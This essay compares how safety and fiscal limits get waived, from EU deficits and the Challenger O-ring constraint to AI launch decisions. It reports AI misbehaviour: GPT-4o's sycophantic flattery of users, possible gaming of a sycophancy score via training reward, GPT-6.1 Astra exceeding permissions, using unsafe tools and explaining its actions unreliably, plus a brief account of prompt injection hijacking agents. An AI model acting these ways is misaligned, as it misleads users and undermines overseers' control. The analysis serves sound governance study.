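A government can also meet a deficit limit on paper while borrowing more. In *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, von Hagen and Wolff (2006) compared governments' reported deficits with the growth in their debt, which should agree over time. If debt grows by 5% of GDP in a year when the reported deficit is 3%, the 2% difference is called a "stock-flow adjustment". The difference can be innocent, as when a government borrows money and puts it in the bank, but it can also conceal spending. For example, when a government gives money to a struggling state railway, recording the payment as a subsidy raises the deficit, while calling it an investment that will earn a market return raises only the debt.

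Between 1980 and 1997, stock-flow adjustments (changes in debt that the deficit doesn't explain) had almost no relationship to deficits in the 15 countries that then made up the EU (a correlation of −0.03). From 1998 to 2003, when stricter enforcement rules applied, the correlation was −0.53, so countries with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. In the main regression, an extra percentage point of stock-flow adjustment went with a reported deficit about a quarter of a point lower.

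The pattern was strongest where the limit was hardest to meet. Among countries whose debt was on course to grow by more than 3% of GDP, an extra point of stock-flow adjustment went with a deficit about 0.6 points lower. Other countries showed no clear pattern once von Hagen and Wolff excluded years of budget surplus. Stock-flow adjustments also offset most of the deficit that came from recessions, when cutting spending does the most economic damage. This fits the theory they were testing, in which governments hide more spending when the rule is harder to obey and less when discovery would hurt them.

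Some countries had good explanations for their adjustments. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of paying off debt. The results held when von Hagen and Wolff excluded these two countries and Sweden. A harder objection is that 1998 was also the eve of the euro, so comparing earlier and later years can't isolate the effect of the enforcement rules. Still, innocent bookkeeping differences are unlikely to have grown in just the countries and years in which governments needed them.

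In 1995 the German government took over 204 billion marks of debt from the agency that had managed former East German companies. The country's statistical office wanted to count the sum in the deficit as well as the debt. Finance minister Theo Waigel objected, and the EU's statistical agency agreed with him. Germany's debt rose by over 6% of GDP more than its deficit implied. In the terms used for release rules, this was reclassification, done openly.

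Researchers could detect the hidden borrowing because governments published both figures. An AI company that publishes one safety score gives outsiders nothing to compare it with. If the company also published the rate at which real users received bad medical advice, outsiders could see whether a fall in the test score had made any difference to those users. The EU's reformed fiscal rules take a similar approach, since projected stock-flow adjustments now affect the spending path each government must follow.

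### Pulled toward the limit

Caselli and Wingender (2018) found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* that the 3% limit probably reduced deficits despite all this evasion. They studied EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. Countries with the limit differed from those without it, so the researchers gave more weight to observations without the limit that closely resembled those with it. They then compared the full range of budget results, from large deficits to large surpluses.

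On average, the limit improved annual budget balances by 1.5% of GDP. At the fifth percentile, where deficits are very large, the balance was 3.1% of GDP better than in the comparison group, so governments that still broke the rule seem to have broken it by less than they otherwise would have. At the 95th percentile, where governments run surpluses, the balance was 1.2% of GDP worse, though this effect was less certain.

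Caselli and Wingender call the limit a "magnet". About 20% of observations moved into a middle range, 86% of them from larger deficits and the rest from larger surpluses. But that range is very wide, from a deficit of 4.3% to a surplus of 3.3%. The study therefore shows fewer extreme results, but it doesn't show that governments steered to a deficit of 2.9%.

Many countries adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so membership itself may explain part of the change. The study also measured reported deficits, so any spending that governments moved off the budget counts as an improvement. Even if half of the average gain was cosmetic, a reduction of 0.75% of GDP a year would remain.

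This is probably the best statistical evidence that a fixed limit can do some good despite waivers, rewriting and creative accounting. A company that breaks its 5% rule by shipping at 6.2% might have shipped at 9% without the rule. But the limit would also draw low scores up toward it. A team whose model scores 1% could let the score rise to 3% and still feel it had a comfortable margin.

### Attempts that auditors noticed

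Company managers are under pressure to report the profits that investors expect. Outside auditors are supposed to stop them from manipulating the figures, but the company pays the auditors. In the laboratory, financial officers reported less aggressively under a less precise standard. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) studied real clients in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*. At one of the five largest accounting firms, 253 auditors described 515 occasions on which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings.

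Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to get the accounting treatment they wanted when the standard was precise, and more likely to leave the transaction alone and argue for a favorable interpretation when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way. The companion paper, *How Are Earnings Managed?* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2003), sorts the same earnings-management attempts by type, including attempts to change when a company records expenses or revenue.

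Auditors required a change in 44% of the attempts. They let the figures stand in 21% because the client had shown that it complied with accounting standards, and in 17% because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. Most of the remaining attempts were too small to matter. The first reason fits a client that engineered a transaction to satisfy a rule, and the second fits one that exploited a vague standard, so neither kind of standard reliably stopped determined managers.

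Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used a precise accounting rule to hide debt, but because the rule was precise, the company had no argument when someone checked the figures. The rule at the time let a company keep certain partnerships off its books if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. Enron built partnerships around that number, but the outside investment in one of them, Chewco, turned out to fall short. In November 2001, Enron had to restate several years of earnings.

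The survey can't show which kind of standard leads to less manipulation overall, because it counted attempts but not how many transactions of each kind gave managers an opportunity. It also covers only attempts that auditors noticed, remembered and chose to describe, so it may have missed well-structured transactions that never looked suspicious. On these data, a company could choose either form of release rule and should expect its product teams to adapt to it.

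The size of the client may matter as much as the wording of the standard. Auditors in the survey were more likely to correct small clients than large ones, which suggests that they gave way to the clients they most needed to keep. However, *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined published accounts and found that auditors reported more conservatively on their larger clients, apparently to protect their own reputations. Both results could be true if auditors are lenient about individual items but strict about the most visible warnings, though neither study settles this. Dependence on a large client is therefore a risk for outside assessors of AI models, but a public reputation for strictness may offset some of it.

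### Expert judgment against a clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a new drug's benefits against its risks before allowing sales. Its expert reviewers earn nothing from the drug's success. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to fund the reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was at first twelve months and later ten. Reviewers can meet it by approving the drug, refusing it or asking for more data.

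In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether deadlines affected the quality of decisions. Approvals clustered shortly before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning label.

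Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 3% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 15% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn, with an interval from about 4% to 46%. FDA officials also disputed the data, saying that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the differences were not statistically significant once they used the agency's own records. The researchers revised their data and defended the finding.

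In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines might have cut short the last stage of deliberation.

On balance the deadline effect looks real, although its size is very uncertain. Part of the pattern may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. But difficult drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline, which the 2008 study put in the safer comparison group.

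The drug studies suggest that judgment can get worse close to a deadline even when the experts have no revenue at stake. A launch committee faces pressure from both the date and the revenue. The studies do not compare judgment with a fixed safety limit, since reviewers used judgment before and after the deadlines. However, the deadline was itself a precise rule. Anyone could count late decisions, while a hasty review might not come to light for years, so reviewers had a stronger incentive to be punctual than to be thorough. An AI company could avoid some of this pressure by announcing a launch date only after its committee has approved the model.

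### Who measured, who could waive and who found out

The four fields differ in who produced the evidence and who could excuse a breach. These differences may explain more about how well the rules held up than the precision of the rules does.

| Field | Who measured | Who could excuse a breach | How public a breach was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Banks reported their own capital, and examiners checked | The main regulator and the FDIC together, with written reasons | Formal enforcement was public, but informal agreements were not |
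| EU deficits | National governments, with checks by the EU's statistical agency | Ministers from the member states | Everyone could see the reported deficit, but hidden spending took work to find |
| Company accounts | Managers, with checks by auditors whom the company paid | Nobody officially, though an auditor could let an item pass | Usually private unless the company had to restate its accounts |
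| Drug approval | Reviewers, using the manufacturer's trials | The FDA could miss its own deadline | Late decisions were easy to count, but poor reviews emerged only through later harm |

Bank regulators applied their rule more consistently than European ministers did, even though the ministers' breach was far more public. The regulators didn't own the banks they closed, and delaying a closure required two agencies' consent. Publicity gave European governments a reason to keep the reported deficit down, but because voters and journalists paid less attention to debt, it also gave them a reason to move spending to where it would appear only in the debt figures.

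France and Germany needed other governments' votes to escape the deficit procedure, but an AI developer's leadership can often exempt its own model from a release rule without anyone else's approval.

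## The Space Shuttle: how a formal launch constraint was waived

In 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's Space Shuttle booster rocket project, could both block launches and waive the block. In July of that year he placed a formal block on launches because a seal had failed, then waived it for every flight that followed. On January 28, 1986, a similar seal failed on the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

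A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces enough memos and sworn testimony to show who waived the launch constraint, who knew about it and what reasons they gave.

### The joint and its two rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied the segments, and workers in Florida connected them at field joints. Another joint held the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint. The secondary ring backed up the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

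A 1977 test showed that as pressure rose inside the casing, the metal on the two sides of the joint bent apart, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center responsible for the boosters, objected to the design in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to their objections.

NASA rated each part by what would happen if it failed. Criticality 1 meant that the failure could destroy the Shuttle, and 1R meant the same for a part with a backup. NASA rated the joint 1R in 1980, although it acknowledged in the same document that the backup might not work once pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall changed the rating to 1 in December 1982. NASA's design rules required a backup for parts of this kind, so the joint now needed a waiver, which headquarters signed on March 28, 1983, a week before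 the sixth flight. Two officials said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied it.

The new rating had little effect on how people thought. Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle program at the time, testified that he still expected two working seals in most cases. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

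### How much damage was acceptable

Inspectors could examine the rings because NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight. The table lists the main events before the block.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
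| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that erosion might happen again |
| January 1985, with the rings at 53°F | Soot beyond the primary rings in two field joints, and signs of heat on a secondary ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Placed a formal block on launches |

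The 1984 decision to accept erosion had a technical basis. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. The April 1985 ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum, which was too low because it assumed that the primary ring would seal.

Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, workers pumped air between the rings to test for leaks. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. As workers raised the pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

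NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted them to get a reliable leak test. That may have been reasonable, since missing a bad ring could be worse than some erosion. But Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of Shuttle flights, left a July 1985 review believing that higher test pressure would reduce erosion. The Rogers Commission noted that four nozzle joints had flown by then after the higher-pressure test, and all four had eroded.

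### Six waivers

Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a serious problem was a launch constraint until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy, however, testified that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at each flight's readiness review by checking whether the latest damage was within past experience. On that reading, the constraint required NASA to discuss the problem but not to fix it.

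The Rogers Commission counted six consecutive waivers before *Challenger*, for flights between July 29, 1985 and January 12, 1986. Five of those six flights came back with erosion or signs of hot gas at a nozzle joint. The waivers are defensible only if the "problem" is defined narrowly, as a primary O-ring that never sealed and let gas reach the secondary ring, which the flight records do not show happening again. If any damage to the rings counts, the case for waiving the constraint was wrong nearly every time.

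Mulloy had imposed the constraint and could waive it himself. NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle program at that level, nor Moore knew about this one. American bank regulators, by contrast, need a second agency's consent to postpone closing a failing bank.

The constraint also covered the nozzle joint, but a field joint failed on *Challenger*. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other. He answered that engineers had blamed the nozzle failure on a weak leak test, and that the field joints already had a stronger one. Repairing only the nozzle joint might therefore have left the fatal flaw in place. But enforcing the constraint would have grounded the Shuttle and given engineers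 time to work on both joints.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although nobody had solved them. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, testified that he requested the closure "because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. On January 23, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy called this a mistake and said he had waived the constraint for *Challenger* too. But because the problem was marked closed, the constraint did not come up at the readiness review, and the seventh waiver was not recorded.

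### A temperature limit proposed the night before

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap as the joint opened. In a test in early 1985, they had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the seal had to form within a fraction of a second.

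That evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F. This was the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Nobody had measured the temperature at which the seal would fail. One participant pointed out that soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. OpenAI's expert testers also had trouble quantifying their concerns in 2025.

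Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and had flown 24 times without one. Thiokol was now proposing one on the eve of a launch, and it might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

Mulloy had a point, because the limit was new and Thiokol had called the condition of the rings acceptable after the 53°F flight. But 24 successes were weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. None of those flights had been colder than 53°F.

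The engineers could have made a better case from data they already had. The managers looked at the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern would have been hard to dismiss.

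Contractors normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe. For this launch, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, since five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held. If the engineers had put the risk of disaster at one in ten, they couldn't have proved that the launch would fail, and NASA couldn't have proved that it was safe, so the decision would have gone against whichever side had to prove its case.

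Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Jerald Mason, the most senior, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. After half an hour, Thiokol recommended launch, arguing that the temperature data were inconclusive and that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches cut away. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich later that night but did not mention the dispute.

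Testimony in the Rogers Commission report suggests that a written temperature limit might have changed the outcome. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that NASA would not have launched if its criteria had included a 53°F limit. He said this in hindsight, but Mulloy defended his silence partly by saying that the launch violated no criterion, and a written limit would have removed that defense.

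But existing limits didn't help much that night. The weather in the booster recovery area was outside its limit, but that limit was advisory and Aldrich went ahead. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, believed that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reclassification was absurd, because that much fuel would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of the right booster and did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature.

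### Deviance that follows the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she reexamined the case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of looking for rule violations and choosing the three most controversial for close study. She concluded that the managers had been following NASA's procedures. The rules provided for waivers, for example, as a formal step.

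Vaughan called the process she found the normalization of deviance. In outline, it has four steps:

1. A test or flight produces an anomaly, such as a burned ring where the design allowed for none.
2. Engineers analyze it, identify a likely cause and estimate how bad it could get.
3. A review accepts the anomaly because it is within that estimate or within past experience, and the next flight goes ahead.
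4. The accepted damage becomes the new baseline, so people compare later damage with it and no longer with the original design.

A worse anomaly starts the sequence again. Each decision may be reasonable given the one before, and nobody has to lie. Vaughan also stressed that information shrinks as it moves up an organization. After the 53°F flight, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that warned about cold. By the top-level review, it had been cut to a single page that didn't mention temperature.

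Her claim that managers followed the rules fits the waivers better than it fits Mulloy's failure to report the constraint, since NASA had a written requirement to report launch constraints. A defender could answer that NASA's reporting rules were disorganized. The Rogers Commission complained that NASA had scattered them over many documents, and a 1983 revision had removed much of what projects had to report.

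### Pressure and override

The rival explanation gives more weight to the schedule and to managers who overruled their engineers. NASA sold launches to satellite owners and had promised cheap, routine access to space. In 1985 it flew only nine missions, but it had scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the Rogers Commission's judgment that the country's reliance on the Shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. At Thiokol, Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer."

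Some evidence points the other way. The Rogers Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. Mason testified that the remarks from Mulloy and Hardy made little difference to him. Thiokol could also have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation, because Hardy had said he would not overrule it.

Each explanation is stronger for a different part of the story. Vaughan's explains well why NASA accepted more and more damage over four years. It explains the final night less well, because the engineers were themselves arguing from past experience. They wanted to stay at or above 53°F, and the rings were at about 31°F when *Challenger* launched. A group that merely accepted whatever it had seen before should have stopped at 53°F. Managers went beyond that experience, and they had a schedule and a contract to protect.

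Vaughan recognized this pressure. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes the culture she identified as one of production pressures, allegiance to hierarchy, and rule-following. The disagreement is largely about whether the managers knew they were trading safety for the schedule. Their testimony can't settle it, because a manager who sincerely believed the launch was safe would probably have said the same things as one who had talked himself into believing it.

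The remedies differ, though. If managers overrode a known danger, a company should take the final decision away from people with a launch date to meet. If they had stopped seeing the danger, it also needs a reviewer who compares each result with the original requirement. When a model scores 6.2% against a 5% limit, that reviewer should ask why it exceeded 5%, even if the company released the last model at 6.1%.

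### *Columbia*

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck its left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven people on board died. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter.

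The board that investigated the accident reported in August 2003 that a large piece of foam had struck a booster in October 2002, and that managers had let two more flights go ahead, the second of them *Columbia*'s last, before engineers finished studying the problem. It also found schedule pressure, because NASA's leaders were determined to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that there was a danger. While *Columbia* was in orbit, they asked for pictures of the wing that might have shown it, but managers did not obtain them.

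NASA had reorganized its safety staff after *Challenger*, so the second accident is good evidence that the problem can survive reform. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter isn't an independent test. Both cases also ended in disaster, whereas engineers who run complicated machines accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone. Without counting those, nobody can say how dangerous accepting them usually is. The near-miss experiments, which varied only the outcome, are better evidence that people mistake luck for safety.

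### Does the comparison fit AI?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), focusing mainly on agents that can read email or run code for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the agent may follow them, a weakness called prompt injection. Rehberger argued that companies come to trust these systems because nothing terrible has happened yet, and then remove human checks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took up the argument and predicted that coding agents would have their own *Challenger* disaster.

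The Shuttle comparison fits how people learn from harmless outcomes, but AI companies have different evidence. An AI product may handle more conversations in a minute than the Shuttle made flights, so a good record can be real evidence that failures in ordinary use are rare. Nobody was trying to make the Shuttle's O-rings fail, but people may attack an AI product, and a good record is much weaker evidence about attacks because attackers may not have tried yet.

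NASA also began with a clear baseline, since the design allowed no erosion. Developers often have no such specification for how a model should behave, which makes it harder to notice that their standards have slipped. Many of the habits that worry Rehberger break no written rule, so they resemble the gradual decline of a committee's judgment more than a series of waivers.

The parallel is closer for a developer that has a written launch block and lets the manager responsible for the launch waive it. Mulloy's constraint was in force for more than six months but stopped none of the seven flights it covered. A developer could guard against this by letting the manager waive a block only once for the same problem. Any second request would go, with the full test results, to someone who has no launch date to meet.

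## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the promise to block launches over behavior

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but the company had no formal launch block like the one Lawrence Mulloy waived. The problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI launched the update anyway, withdrew it within days, and then promised to let such faults block future launches.

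OpenAI gave its own account on May 2, 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added much detail from inside the company, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The tests that HH passed

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

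The evidence about HH came from several sources, and only some of it could stop a launch.

| Evidence | Power over the launch | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Could block | Passed |
| Tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) | Mainly tracked progress | Not given in OpenAI's account |
| Sycophancy test | None in the launch process | None |
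| Hands-on testing by staff | Leaders weighed it | "Felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Leaders weighed it | Users liked it |

OpenAI ruled out versions that failed on safety, then relied heavily on popularity to choose among the rest. That method favors flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose users' return rate depends equally on how useful a version is and how much it flatters them, and that usefulness and flattery vary independently and by the same amount. On average, half of the winning version's lead in return rate will come from flattery. The more versions engineers try, the more flattering the winner is likely to be.

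OpenAI also had reason to doubt that frequent use meant a good product. In late 2024, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but a higher return rate was still ambiguous evidence of a good product.

### Why the testers lost

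Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because it is harder to excuse leaders for overruling a specific warning than a vague one.

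OpenAI's leaders asked whether to withhold an update with good scores and satisfied users solely because of testers' subjective doubts. By framing the decision this way, they put the burden of proof on the testers, much as NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

Defenders of case-by-case judgment can point out that experienced testers noticed a fault that the formal tests had missed. Critics can reply that the leaders were free to act on the testers' warning but instead trusted the A/B test, which suggested that people would use the model more. The critics have the stronger case on commercial pressure, because the testers judged well but only the leaders had the power to stop the launch.

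The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of them was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so checking them separately would not have been enough.

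### Whether a numerical limit would have stopped HH

There is a good case that it would have. A researcher had described the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. A fairly crude test might have been enough, since users found the fault within hours by asking simple questions.

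A failing score would also have given the testers a number to set against the A/B results before launch. If the score came with a limit, anyone who wanted to launch would have needed a waiver. The testers' actual complaint, that HH felt wrong, was much easier to set aside.

The case against a fixed limit is that it needs a test, and OpenAI's launch process had none for sycophancy. HH passed the fixed criteria that did exist, so if OpenAI had followed those alone, it would have launched HH without considering the testers' doubts. To block HH by rule, OpenAI would have needed a broader requirement, such as a test for every behavior the Model Spec discourages. That would have covered sycophancy but delayed launches while staff wrote and checked the tests.

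The limit would also have needed a sensible baseline. Suppose a test had found sycophantic answers in 6% of conversations with a version from January, 11% with one from March and 18% with HH. An absolute limit of 10% would have blocked both later versions. A rule that no update may be more than five percentage points worse than the version in use would have blocked HH but allowed the March version. It would also have allowed OpenAI to reach 18% gradually, through intermediate updates at 10% and 14%.

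The missing sycophancy test probably mattered more than the missing limit. If OpenAI's leaders had seen a bad sycophancy score, they might have held HH back even with no rule requiring it. But they might also have dismissed the score because users liked HH, and a limit would have made that harder.

### What OpenAI promised

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch and to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as "blocking concerns". It said it would "commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. A proxy measurement is indirect, such as a count of compliments used as a rough sign of sycophancy.

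This commitment lets OpenAI block a launch based on judgment but sets no clear threshold for doing so. OpenAI gave no limit for any score and did not say how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection is serious. It also wrote of "weighing" quantitative and qualitative signals. Leaders could therefore listen to a tester, decide the problem was minor and launch without clearly breaking the promise.

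OpenAI had justified launching HH by the positive signals from users. After May 2, the promise meant that good A/B results were no longer enough to answer a serious concern about behavior, so leaders would have to argue that the concern was mistaken or minor. Outsiders can rarely check how such a dispute was settled, but a tester inside the company can now cite a public commitment, which the testers of HH could not do.

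OpenAI had a sound reason not to limit the promise to numerical results, because those results had just failed to reveal the problem. It could still have made the procedure precise. For example, if two of five testers objected, the launch would wait a week, and anyone who overruled them would have to sign a written explanation. The testers would still use their judgment, but leaders couldn't ignore their objections.

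### The version that came back

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the rollback, described GG as "more balanced". But chief executive Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

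The new promise covered launches, and GG had already launched, so OpenAI could restore a version with the same kind of fault without breaking the promise. A developer could close this gap by applying its behavior criteria to every model in use and requiring any rollback to go to the latest version that meets them. In the invented example, OpenAI would have had to return to the January version under the 10% limit.

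Over the following months, ChatGPT drew some people into long conversations that encouraged false beliefs. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to a hospital and three died. These cases don't show how much harm GG did, because the count doesn't distinguish between versions of ChatGPT. Some crises would also have coincided with ChatGPT use by chance, since it reached 800 million weekly users that year.

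### A test without a pass mark, and a goal with one

OpenAI did begin testing for sycophancy. The system card for GPT-5, a public account of the model's safety tests released in August 2025, gave sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement might have come from the model learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. Early measurements among real users were more reassuring, with sycophancy down 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The card did not specify a score at which OpenAI would have withheld the model.

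As of September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had headings for hallucination, obeying restrictions and deceiving users, but its chapters on health and alignment had none for sycophancy. OpenAI may have measured it under another heading. Still, a limit on sycophancy would be easier to enforce if the company reported the same measure of it for each model, because outsiders could see whether it was rising.

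GPT-5 initially replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. A sycophancy limit of 0.10 that covered restored models would have prevented this. There was a reasonable case for giving adults the choice, and removing the model overnight had upset people who relied on it. But the people most attached to a flattering chatbot may include those it harms most, so their requests to bring it back were poor evidence that it was safe.

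In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

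A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone relaxed a safety test to meet it. But the growth goal had a number and a deadline, and the promise about behavior didn't. At the end of December, a manager could say exactly how far ChatGPT was from the growth goal but could argue indefinitely about whether it was still too sycophantic.

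### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known case of OpenAI holding back a model over its behavior is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved on September 28, 2026, about seventeen months after the promise. The model worked more persistently on difficult tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also explained what it had done less reliably.

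In the fuller statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, safety chief Saachi Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope, meaning within what the user has authorized, and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Engineers face this trade-off in training, because a model that pushes harder to finish a job may also exceed its permissions. They can face it even if the launch decision depends on a fixed minimum score for staying within scope, so Jain's statement need not mean that OpenAI weighed safety against usefulness in deciding whether to launch.

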